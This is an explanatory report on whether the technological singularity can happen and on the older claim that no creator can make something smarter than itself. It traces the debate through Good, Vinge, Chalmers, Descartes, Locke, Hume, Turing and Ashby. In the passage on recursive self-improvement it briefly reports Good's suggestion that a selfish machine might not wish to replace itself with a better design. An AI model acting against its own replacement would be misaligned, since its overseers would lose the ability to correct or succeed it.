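# The singularity argument and the claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself

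## The two claims and the terms they use

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Those who expect it reason roughly as follows. People will build a machine more intelligent than any human. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so that machine will be better at it than its makers were, and it will design a machine better than itself. The next machine will do the same, and machine intelligence will soon far exceed anything a human brain can manage. The strongest form of the prediction adds that this process will begin within decades.

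An older view denies that the process can start, because no creator can make something more intelligent than itself. This report calls this claim the creator limit. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, explains the intuition behind it in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. He notes that puppets do not breathe, statues do not reproduce, and most things people make in their own image are inferior to them. He then asks where the extra intelligence will come from if people are to build intelligences greater than their own.

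The intuition is stronger when stated as an argument. A machine does what it does because its designer made it that way. A designer can put into a machine only what the designer already has, so nothing the machine does can go beyond the designer. W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, already described an argument of this kind as well known. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The critic in his paper reasons that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so "can do no more than he can". Ashby thought the argument plausible enough to need a careful answer, and believed he had one.

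Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, found the same puzzle in religion. In *God and Golem, Inc*, he discussed the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, where the Devil plays a game against God. The Devil is God's creature and seems to draw all his power to act from God, so it is hard to see how the contest could be real. Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, could "play a significant game with his own creature", and he had in mind the inventors of machines that play draughts. The best-known philosophical precursor of the creator limit is René Descartes's seventeenth-century principle that a total cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect.

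The modern case for the singularity begins with the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Good (1965) developed this remark into the version that later writers quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and added that he would not try to guess the principles on which ultraintelligent machines would design their successors. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching a "singularity" in human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term its present use in 1983, and Vinge (1993) brought it to a wider public in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The roboticist Hans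 Moravec estimated how soon computers would match the brain's raw processing power, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised these ideas in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

### Three meanings of "singularity"

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up three separate ideas under that word.

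One idea, accelerating change, is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent pace of change is a poor guide to the future pace. Kurzweil and others add the bolder claim that technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, and that people can extend these curves to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

Another sense of "singularity" is a point beyond which people can't predict the future. On this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and once technology produces minds better than human ones, the future will be fundamentally different from anything people have known. The strong version is that nobody can predict such a future at all, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing chess as well as Deep Blue. Vinge originally used the term in this sense, and in his 1993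 essay he described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded".

The remaining idea, the intelligence explosion, comes from Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, the result is a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared the bold version, in which each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, to a nuclear chain reaction.

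The modest versions of the three support one another, but the bold versions conflict. Yudkowsky showed this with the example of someone who uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make forecasts for 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, the forecaster is claiming to predict what is unpredictable under the horizon thesis, and is also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the work.

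In *The Singularity* (2010), which tries to put the argument into premises and a conclusion, the philosopher David Chalmers notes another, very strict sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level machines take over the designing. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would have to happen in that time. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers says physics rules out a literal infinity, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He himself uses "singularity" more moderately, to mean Good's intelligence explosion,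 with or without a speed explosion.

Accelerating change could continue even if the creator limit holds, because faster chips and cheaper gene sequencing do not require a machine smarter than its makers. The prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion both require such a machine, and the explosion also requires machines to keep making machines smarter than themselves. Advocates of the singularity and defenders of the creator limit therefore disagree mainly about the intelligence explosion.

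Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity. Chalmers roughly describes it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Recursive self-improvement is the process that is supposed to lead to superintelligence, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round. The term is used loosely, covering both a system that changes itself and one that designs a better successor. Good (1962) observed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and suggested that people let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The loop also doesn't have to run inside a single program. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through better AI software, better chip technology and greater chip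 production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

### What it means to surpass a creator

Both claims also depend on whether "surpass" means beating the creator at one task or at every task. The Technium says that schoolchildren use calculators thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be, and hardly anyone notices. If one task is enough, calculators refuted the creator limit decades ago, and machines surpassed people long ago without a singularity following. If every task is required, calculators are no evidence for either side, because they cannot plan a journey, follow a conversation or design a calculator.

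If "smarter" means better at one task, the creator limit is false and the forecast is trivial, so both claims need a notion of general ability. Muehlhauser (2012) defines intelligence as the capacity for efficient optimisation across many domains, that is, for bringing about preferred outcomes in many kinds of situation without wasting resources. A calculator is very efficient in a single domain and useless outside it. Good set a much higher standard, a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

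The explosion may not need that much. John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012), follows Chalmers in arguing that it does not matter whether intelligence is a single thing. Machines need only a capacity that can amplify itself and that goes along with other practically important capacities, such as the ability to do science. A machine could be bad at poetry and still set off an explosion if it were better than its makers at making machines. Making machines involves several skills, including mathematics, programming, planning experiments and judging which results to trust, and arithmetic is a small part of it.

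The comparison doesn't have to involve consciousness, because Chalmers stipulates that intelligence here means behaviour, or the outputs a system produces. A philosopher who thinks that no machine truly understands anything can still ask whether a machine's outputs are better than ours. The creator limit is of interest only if it also rules out machines with better outputs.

Speed raises a different difficulty. A calculator follows procedures that its designers understand, and they could reach the same answers given enough time, but the calculator works quickly and without mistakes. Vinge distinguished two grades of superhuman machine. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs faster. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and who, over years of the prisoner's own time, would surely come up with helpful advice that led to release. At that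 ratio, the prisoner does about 19,000 years of thinking in one week outside the cell. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. This makes for a fairer test of the creator limit, because a defender of the limit could accept that machines are faster than people and deny only that they are better. In practice, though, greater speed is hard to distinguish from better thinking. A researcher with 19,000 years to spend on a problem would produce work that no ordinary researcher could produce in a lifetime, and someone who saw only the work might conclude that the researcher was more intelligent.

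"Creator" could also mean one engineer, the best human mind alive, or humanity as a whole with its accumulated knowledge. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, including its designers, but they relied on methods of calculation that other people had worked out over centuries and on factories that other people had built. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes it as the view that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than "their human creators". That phrase fits a single designer and a whole civilisation equally well.

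Chalmers's threshold for greater-than-human AI is the most intelligent individual human. A machine could pass that threshold and be more intelligent than each member of the team that built it, yet fall short of what the team achieves by working together and drawing on published science. Surpassing one designer is a modest feat, as pupils sometimes surpass their teachers. The creator limit is much harder to refute if it concerns everything that people can do together. The intelligence explosion is also harder to start in that case, because the machine has to improve on the work of a research community.

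### How the claims bear on each other

The singularity argument is a forecast, while the creator limit is a claim that something is impossible. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* flatly denies that any discernible principle would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive. The creator limit, if true, would be such a principle.

Chalmers divides the path to superintelligence into three stages: a machine at human level, a machine above the most intelligent human, and a machine far above that. If no creator can make something smarter than itself, people could still build a machine that equals them. Neither they nor that machine could build a more intelligent one, so the intelligence explosion would fail at its first step.

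A speed explosion might still be possible, however. If the creator limit applies to the quality of minds, it does not rule out a machine exactly as intelligent as its designers that runs on faster and faster hardware, some of which it helps to design. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent for a similar reason. A proof of the creator limit would rule out superintelligence in the strict sense, but it would leave open the problem Vinge illustrates with a prisoner who thinks far faster than his captors.

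Disproving the creator limit would not show that an intelligence explosion is possible. The limit is false if even one creator can make something smarter than itself, but an explosion needs a series of such creators. In Danaher's formulation, each machine in the series creates a more intelligent successor, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. If human engineers built a machine smarter than themselves, that would refute the creator limit but leave open whether the machine could do the same.

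Even if some creators can make something smarter than themselves, humans may not be among them. Kelly accepts that lesser things sometimes produce greater ones, because evolution, which is not clever, produced human minds. But he points out that a frog could not invent a mind better than its own, and that a chimpanzee probably could not either. A mind may have to reach some threshold of intelligence before it can design a smarter one, and people may have assumed too readily that they are above it. Kelly writes that we can "vaguely imagine" a greater mind, and that we mistake this for the ability to build one. His worry is weaker than the creator limit because it concerns only human ability, but if correct, it would also stop the intelligence explosion. Evidence can settle whether he is right. Kelly wrote that the record of attempts to build such minds was bleak, based on the AI systems of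 his day.

A machine smarter than people would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. Danaher arranges the possible positions on a scale, from no human-level AI, through human-level AI and greater-than-human AI, to a full explosion, and a person can consistently accept any point on it without accepting the next. He put the probability of greater-than-human AI at about 0.75 but declined to give a figure for the explosion, which also depends on whether abilities amplify themselves and whether resources run short. Vinge himself described how the future might look without a singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, leaving people with very powerful machines that they could not develop further.

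Both claims are separate from predictions about dates. Chalmers accepted the argument for an explosion but allowed centuries for its first stage, and he added the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Missed deadlines are therefore weak evidence for the creator limit. A forecast of superhuman machines by 2000 may have failed because of slow software progress, too little money or overconfidence. A machine that outdid its makers at the full range of their intellectual work would refute the creator limit, whenever it was built and whether or not an explosion followed.

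## Descartes's principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes uses his principle about causes as a step in a proof that God exists. He does not discuss whether people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves. By the start of the Third Meditation, he has set aside every belief he can find a reason to doubt, and is certain only that he is a thinking thing with various ideas in his mind. To find out whether anything else exists, he looks for an idea that he could not have produced by himself, because such an idea would need a cause outside him.

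According to Descartes, the "total and efficient cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself, a rule philosophers now call the causal adequacy principle. An efficient cause is whatever makes a thing exist, which for a statue is the sculptor's work on the marble. The total cause is everything that contributes to the effect. Descartes argues that an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and that a cause cannot give what it does not have. He concludes that something cannot come from nothing, and that a more perfect thing, by which he means one with more reality, cannot come from a less perfect one. A stone, for example, can begin to exist only if its cause contains everything that goes into the stone.

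### Degrees and kinds of reality

Descartes thinks that reality comes in degrees, and that the less a thing depends on other things, the more reality it has. The shape of a piece of wax cannot exist without the wax, so the shape (a "mode," in his terms) has less reality than the wax (a "substance"). God, an infinite substance, depends on nothing and so has the most reality.

Descartes sent his manuscript to other scholars and printed their criticisms with his replies. One of them, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, asked whether Descartes really thought that one thing could be "more of a thing than another". Descartes answered that a substance is more of a thing than a mode, and that an infinite, self-sufficient substance is more of a thing than a finite, dependent one. He added that incomplete substances, if they exist, rank between modes and complete substances, and he called all of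 this self-evident. *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Hobbes, Descartes and Arnauld, 2006) gives their exchange in modern English.

He also distinguishes two kinds of reality. Formal reality is the reality a thing has because it actually exists. Objective reality belongs only to ideas and is the reality of whatever the idea represents. The idea of a stone and the idea of the stone's colour have equal formal reality, since both are modes of a mind, but the first has more objective reality because a stone is a substance and a colour is not. This use of "objective" is almost the reverse of the modern one. Schmitter, in *The Third Meditation on objective being*, calls it "a bit of medieval shoptalk" and reports an argument that the theologian John Duns Scotus introduced it to describe how a known thing is present in the knower's mind.

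Descartes then extends his principle from things to ideas, claiming that the cause of an idea must have at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality. One idea may come from another, but the series must end in something that really has what the later ideas only represent. In *Lectures on Meditation Three*, the philosopher Mattey (2011) points out that the extended rule does not follow from the original one, and finds a possible exception in the scholastic philosophy of Descartes's day. Francisco Suárez held that the senses take in only a thing's accidents, such as its colour, and that the mind forms its idea of the substance afterwards. If Suárez was right, a cause of lower rank produces an idea of something higher. Descartes avoided this result by denying that people know substances through the senses.

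A cause does not have to resemble its effect, because Descartes allows it to contain what is in the effect either "formally" or "eminently", which the modern English version translates as "straightforwardly" or "in a higher form". God can cause someone's idea of a triangle without being triangular, because God has something greater that can produce the same effect. Descartes also applies this to himself. As a thinking thing he has no length or shape, but he could still be the source of his ideas of them, since they are only modes and he is a substance. Mattey observes that this difference in rank is the only reason Descartes gives. Thomas Aquinas had explained containment in a higher form by a creative essence in God, and it is hard to say what the human equivalent would be.

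### The proof of God and the ingenious machine

Descartes applies these distinctions to his ideas one by one. His ideas of bodies contain so little that he thinks he could have made them up. He could have put together his ideas of animals, angels and other people from his ideas of himself, bodies and God. The remaining idea, that of God, represents a substance that is infinite, independent, supremely intelligent and supremely powerful. Because Descartes is finite, he does not contain that much reality, either straightforwardly or in a higher form. He concludes that the idea must have come from an infinite being, which must therefore exist.

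Descartes considers other ways he might have come by the idea of God. One possibility is that he already has all of God's perfections in an undeveloped form, since his knowledge is growing and he sees no reason why it should stop. He replies that an undeveloped perfection cannot cause anything, and that knowledge which keeps increasing never becomes actually infinite. He denies only that a finite mind could grow into an infinite one. He puts no upper limit on what a finite mind could learn, and elsewhere in the same Meditation he calls knowledge a mere "accident" of a thinking substance, much easier to acquire than existence.

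Descartes then considers whether several partial causes came together, each supplying the idea of one perfection. He rejects this as well, but for a reason that applies only to God. Unity is one of God's chief perfections, and separate causes could not have given Descartes the idea of all the perfections joined inseparably in one being.

Descartes introduced the machine in reply to an objection by Johannes Caterus, a Dutch theologian. Their exchange opens *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* by Caterus, Descartes and Mersenne (2006), the first part of the same edition. Caterus argued that objective reality is only a label, and a label doesn't need a cause. On his view, saying that the sun is "in" someone's mind means that the person is thinking of it. Descartes asked him to suppose that someone has the idea of a very intricate machine. Saying that the person's mind produced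 the idea would not answer the question, because minds produce all ideas and the question is why this one contains such an intricate design. The person may have seen a real machine of that design, studied mechanics thoroughly, or had a mind subtle enough to invent the machine without prior knowledge. In each case, Descartes says, the cause must contain all the intricacy in the idea, either straightforwardly or in a higher form.

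Mattey finds the analogy puzzling because human creativity seems able to produce structures more intricate than anything the designer has encountered. Descartes could answer that the inventor's mind contains the intricacy in a higher form, but the only evidence for that is that the inventor invented the machine. If a cause contains in a higher form whatever it turns out to produce, nobody can use the principle to predict what an inventor cannot produce.

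The second set of objections came mainly from the friar Marin Mersenne and his circle of scientists and philosophers. They argued that people could form the idea of God unaided, by starting from their own degree of perfection and adding further degrees without end. They also pointed out that people have an idea of angels, which are more perfect than people, although no angel gave it to them. Descartes replied that the power to keep adding degrees without end must itself come from a more perfect being. He entirely agreed about angels, since a human mind can form the idea of an angel by combining its ideas of God and of human beings. He therefore accepted that a person can conceive of a finite mind better than any human one without having met such a mind.

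### Flies, plants and the missing cause

Mersenne's group also offered a counterexample. They argued that flies, other animals and plants arise from sun, rain and earth, which are not alive, and that life is nobler than any merely bodily existence. The effect would therefore have a perfection that its cause lacks. Many educated people at the time believed that small creatures arose in this way, without parents.

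Descartes answered that animals have no reason, so any perfection they have is one that lifeless bodies have too. He regarded an animal as a complicated machine whose life consists in how its parts fit together and move. If animals do have some further perfection, he said, they must have received it from somewhere else, and sun, rain and earth are not the whole cause. He added that it would be irrational to doubt the principle just because someone had failed to find everything that goes into making a fly.

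Descartes was right to suspect that the list of causes was incomplete. In 1668 the Italian physician Francesco Redi showed that maggots appear in meat only when flies can reach it to lay their eggs. Evolution has since provided a far better example of life and intelligence arising from causes that have neither. But Descartes's answer means that no observation could count against his principle. Whenever an effect seems to have more in it than its causes, he can deny that the extra feature counts as a perfection, or he can say that some of the causes are missing from the list.

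A defender of the creator limit who borrows this answer gives up the limit. Suppose a machine outperforms its designer at every kind of intellectual work. The defender could say, as Descartes said of life, that the machine's ability is only an arrangement of parts and adds no new perfection, but then the principle does not rule out building such machines. Or the defender could say that the ability came partly from causes other than the designer, but then a designer can make something more intelligent than himself with the help of those causes.

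### The principle turned on machines

Neither Descartes nor his critics in these exchanges drew any conclusion about the intelligence of machines from his principle. He and Caterus discussed a machine only as an example of a complicated idea. Ashby took up the question for machines three centuries later, in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" The critic in his 1956 paper reasons from maker to machine much as Descartes reasons from cause to effect. Ashby rejected the critic's conclusion, arguing that a machine can take over the hard part of intelligence, which is selecting the right answer from many.

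With the principle as its first premise, the argument for the creator limit runs as follows:

1. The total cause of a thing has at least as much reality as the thing.
2. The designer is the total cause of the machine.
3. A more intelligent thing has more reality than a less intelligent one.
4. Therefore no machine is more intelligent than its designer.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The first is the causal adequacy principle, which Descartes supports by saying that any surplus in the effect would have come from nothing. Mattey cites an objection from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. A thing that arose without a cause would have no cause at all, rather than a cause named "nothing" that was too poor in reality to produce it. The principle compares effects with their causes, so it cannot show that everything has a cause. Mattey thinks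 that Descartes has the order of proof backwards, and that the principle depends on the claim that nothing comes from nothing. Descartes insisted on the opposite order in the Second Replies, where he says that "nothing" cannot be a cause because it would not contain what is in the effect.

Someone can accept that everything has a cause and still doubt the first premise, because it also assumes that causes pass on something they already have. Descartes's example was that only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can heat a cold object. Yet quicklime and water, both cold, become very hot when mixed. Physicists explain that the heat comes from chemical energy the quicklime and water already held, and that the total energy stays the same. This is close to what Descartes had in mind, and it is convincing because physicists can measure the energy before and after. Nobody has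 shown that intelligence is a conserved quantity like energy, although some writers have looked for one in information theory.

The second premise is false of every real machine. Like the makers of calculators, an engineer who designs a computer program relies on other people's mathematics and hardware, and on tests that show which designs work. If the program learns from examples, those are also part of the total cause. Mattey similarly points out that a person's parents are efficient causes of the person, but the total cause also includes the parents' ancestors and whatever produced those ancestors. Descartes denied that a group of partial causes could explain the idea of God, because of God's unity, but a machine has no such unity, so many causes can contribute to it.

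If the defender counts the machine's total cause instead of just its designer, the argument shows at most that a machine cannot exceed everything that went into it, including the human knowledge its makers used and the evidence it learned from. A machine within that limit could still be more intelligent than any person who ever lived. Descartes also believed that nothing finite can keep itself in existence, and that God preserves everything from one moment to the next by the same power that created it. On that view, the total cause of any machine includes an infinite being, so the principle sets no limit on how intelligent a finite machine could be.

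Descartes gave a similar answer about parents, who often have a child more intelligent than either of them and so seem to be an exception to the creator limit. He says that his parents did not produce him as a thinking thing. In his view, they only "implanted certain dispositions" in the matter that his mind inhabits, and his mind came from God. A defender of the limit who doesn't share this view of the mind needs another reason why parents can produce something smarter than themselves but engineers cannot.

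The third premise wrongly equates reality with intelligence. On the scale that Descartes gave Hobbes, a brilliant mathematician and a dull one rank equally because both are finite substances. A person and a cleverer machine are also both finite, so the machine would not need a cause that ranks higher than a person. In Descartes's own terms, the machine would rank even lower. He thought that bodies cannot think, so whatever a machine does comes from the shape and motion of its parts, which are modes.

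A defender could point out that Descartes sometimes makes finer distinctions. He agreed with Mersenne that angels are more perfect than people, although both are finite, and he spoke of one design as more intricate than another. If "more perfect" always means "has more reality", there must be many degrees within the middle rank, and intelligence might separate them. This is the best textual support for the third premise. But Descartes never says how to measure these finer degrees, and he counts knowledge as an accident of a mind. The defender would also need to show that a machine with better outputs than a person ranks higher on the finer scale. Descartes would have denied this, because he did not think that machines had minds.

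### Locke, the argument from design and Hume

A defender could drop the word "reality" and claim that intelligence can come only from at least as much intelligence. The English philosopher John Locke came close to this claim in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690). In Book 4, chapter 10, he argues that something must have existed from eternity, since otherwise nothing would exist now. He holds that this first being must think, because matter without thought could no more produce a thinking being than nothing could produce matter. Dividing matter into smaller particles would not produce thought either, he says, because small particles push and resist one another just as large ones do, and putting them together only changes their positions. Locke adds that the first being must have every perfection that will ever exist, because it cannot give a perfection that it does not have,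 either in fact or in a higher degree.

The last step repeats Descartes's principle and counts intelligence as a perfection, but Locke applies it only to the first being. Human makers already think, so they meet his requirement that thought come from something that thinks. Earlier in the same book, he says that, for all people know, God could give some suitably arranged system of matter the power to think. Locke's argument therefore requires a thinking being somewhere in the history of any thought, but it doesn't settle whether people could build a thinking machine or whether that machine could think better than they do.

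The argument from design infers a maker from the thing made. A person who finds a watch concludes that an intelligent being made it, because its parts work together for a purpose. By the same reasoning, the eye and the planets' motions, which also look well arranged, must have an intelligent maker, whose mind is as much greater than ours as nature is greater than a watch. If this reasoning is sound, the quality of a work is a guide to the quality of its maker's mind. That would give some support to the creator limit, since a machine more impressive than human minds would point to a maker more impressive than human minds.

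Hume examined the design argument in *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. In the book, Cleanthes defends the argument and Philo, a sceptic, attacks it. Philo says that people infer a builder from a house because they have seen many builders at work, but nobody has seen a world being made. He also says that if order in matter needs an explanation, so does order in a mind, so the argument only replaces one thing that needs explaining with another.

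His most useful reply for assessing the creator limit is about a ship. Someone who admires a large and complicated ship will think very highly of the carpenter, and may be surprised to find that he is a "stupid mechanic" who copied other people. The skill in the ship built up over centuries of trials, mistakes and corrections. Philo suggests that a world might have come about in the same way, after many botched attempts. A maker of ordinary ability can produce something far beyond what he could have worked out alone if he inherits the results of other people's trials. Descartes's phrase "total cause" allows for this inheritance, but the creator limit leaves it out by comparing a machine with its designer alone.

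Philo also names sources of order other than thought. A tree passes on its organisation to the trees that grow from its seeds without knowing anything about it, and animals do the same for their young. In everyday experience, he says, reason arises from generation, since every thinking person was once an embryo, while nobody has seen reason give rise to generation. If Cleanthes answered that a designer made the first trees and animals, he would be assuming what he set out to prove, that order must ultimately come from a mind. Hume had no theory of how organisms came to be so well adapted, so he could only show that the inference to a designer was weak. That still undermines a creator limit that relies on the same inference.

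### Descartes's own case against thinking machines

Descartes wrote about machines that imitate people in the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), but he did not use the causal adequacy principle there. Wheeler notes in *God's Machines* (2008) that Descartes compared living bodies to clocks and to the expensive automata wealthy people bought to amaze their guests, and that he thought bodily mechanisms alone could account for memory, appetite and some simple kinds of learning. Descartes also accepted that a machine might do some things better than people do, so he had no objection to a machine that beats its maker at one task.

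Descartes proposed two tests for telling a machine from a person. The first is whether it can use language. He accepted that a machine could utter words when touched, perhaps asking what the person wanted or crying out in pain. But he thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words in different ways to answer sensibly whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test is whether it can act well in all kinds of situations. He thought a machine that did some things well would fail at others, which would show that it was not acting from understanding.

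Both tests rest on Descartes's view that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, and that no machine could have enough arrangements for all the situations in a human life. People can handle them all because they have reason, which he calls a "universal instrument". Wheeler reads the language test as a special case of the action test, though other scholars treat the two as separate.

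The strength of the claim depends on how one reads the phrase *moralement impossible*, literally "morally impossible". Wheeler follows the scholar John Cottingham in reading it as "impossible for all practical purposes". On that reading, Descartes was predicting from what he knew of machines, and he accepted that later science might prove him wrong. But he thought no discovery could overturn the causal adequacy principle.

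The digital computer changed what people mean by a machine, because a single computer can run any program. But Wheeler did not think in 2008 that computers had resolved Descartes's doubt. A general-purpose reasoner has to work out which parts of its knowledge are relevant to what it is doing, which researchers call the frame problem. In an example Wheeler takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch its power source from a room that also contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the power source, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot blows up. An improved robot checks every consequence of every plan before it acts, so it never moves. Machines made of many special-purpose parts avoid this problem, but then Descartes's doubt returns, since nobody can build in a part for every situation.

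Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are strong evidence against Descartes on the language test. After training on enormous amounts of text, they can answer remarks that nobody foresaw and change their answers when the context changes. One network, with one set of learned numbers, translates, writes programs, explains jokes and discusses philosophy, without a separate mechanism for each reply. A model told that a bomb is on the wagon will usually point out that moving the wagon moves the bomb, although no programmer wrote a rule about bombs or wagons. The models still make mistakes about what is relevant, but so do people, and Descartes's test required only the ability of the dullest person.

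The action test is harder to judge because Descartes had in mind "all the contingencies of life". Many of these require a body, so a system that works through text does not show that a machine could cope with all of them. Descartes also meant the tests to expose machines that lack understanding, and a philosopher can accept that a language model passes one of them and still deny that it understands what it says. But that denial concerns what happens inside the machine, while the creator limit is about whether its outputs can be better than ours. Neither test settles that question, because a machine could pass both and be no more capable than an ordinary person.

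## How a designer can build something better than itself

The creator limit also has a secular form that doesn't rely on degrees of reality. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." People who repeat the remark usually add the word "only". The remark then implies that a machine does only what its programmer knew how to order, so its work cannot be better than the programmer's knowledge.

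The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he also proposed judging machines by their conversation. He first cited the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had said that her remark did not rule out a future machine that learns. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital machine, so if any such machine can originate something, Babbage's engine could have too. Turing thought this had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

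### Surprise and the child machine

Some critics make a different version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. This reply is weak on its own, since a faulty clock also surprises its owner. But Turing also said the objection rests on a mistaken assumption that philosophers and mathematicians tend to make, that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. If that were true, a programmer who knew a program would already know everything it could produce. A designer can give a machine rules without knowing everything that follows from them, just as mathematicians have spent more than two thousand years working out the consequences of Euclid's axioms, which fit on a page.

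Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict the next. Nobody would call the program cleverer than Turing, though. To refute the claim that no creator can make something smarter than itself, one has to show that a machine's output can be better than its designer's, not just hard to predict.

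Turing's proposal for a learning machine comes closer to showing how a designer can build something better than itself. He guessed that a program able to pass his conversation test would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need some fifty years to write it, if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. In the simplest form of teaching, a punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward makes it more likely. Turing taught one such machine a few things, though he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

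Lovelace's sentence remains true of a child machine, but it no longer limits what the machine can do. The programmers know how to order the machine to learn, and what it learns then depends on its lessons. Turing expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". A program's rules fix how it will respond to any history, so it seems paradoxical that learning could change them. Turing answered that the rules for learning stay fixed while lesser, temporary rules change under them, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

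A pupil can learn things its teacher doesn't know. Someone who can't find the way through a maze can still see whether the pupil has come out, and reward it. Turing did accept that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals the teacher gives. But this limits only the amount of information, and the teacher need not have had that information beforehand. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

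### Ashby's selection amplifier

Ashby turned this idea into a general account of how a machine can exceed its designer. He started from the claim that new ideas are easy to produce. A child who doodles might write down a correct equation of thirteen symbols. If each symbol could be any of fifty signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify the equation. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, bouncing left and right, produce that sequence of digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. Neither the child nor the air is a mathematician, because both produce false equations just as readily. As the child learns mathematics, it writes fewer false ones.

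Ashby concludes that the hard part of intelligence is selection, or picking the right item from a set of possibilities. He measures selection in bits. A choice between two equally likely items is one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of items. A selection amplifier needs a source of variation, a test, and a way to keep whatever passes the test. The designer supplies the test, and the machine handles the variation and retention.

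Ashby gives the everyday example of a telephone call. He needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection because 50,000 is about 2 to the power 15.6. Ashby's one-bit choice has led to a selection more than fifteen times as large, because he chose from two plumbers and his secretary chose from 50,000 numbers.

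Ashby compares this with a factory. He imagines medieval engineers, who knew levers and pulleys, saying that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Today one stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps all the wheels of a factory turning. He spends a little energy lifting the coal, which releases far more when it burns. This amplifies his power without violating the conservation of energy, because most of the energy was in the coal.

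This analogy shows why Ashby's argument holds even if information obeys something like a conservation law. The directory in the telephone example corresponds to the coal, since its compilers had already matched names to numbers. Information cannot come from nothing, but here it comes from the directory as well as the caller.

However, the telephone example doesn't show that the secretary is cleverer than the caller. She makes a selection of 15.6 bits by following the alphabet. A large selection is a sign of intelligence only when it is hard to make, and the number of bits doesn't measure that difficulty. Ashby was careless about this when he wrote that an amplifier as powerful as the workman's engine would give a person an IQ of a million. IQ scores compare people with one another, so multiplying one by ten thousand gives a meaningless number. His examples do show that a small choice by a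 designer can lead to a large selection.

### The Homeostat

Ashby also gave a proof. Let *x* be the state of whatever the designer wants to change, and let a tester check whether *x* meets a stated condition. The tester keeps disturbing *x* at random while it fails and leaves it alone when it passes. If the whole system ever settles permanently at some state, that state must meet the condition, because otherwise the tester would still be disturbing it. The designer must specify the condition and the tester, but doesn't have to find the state.

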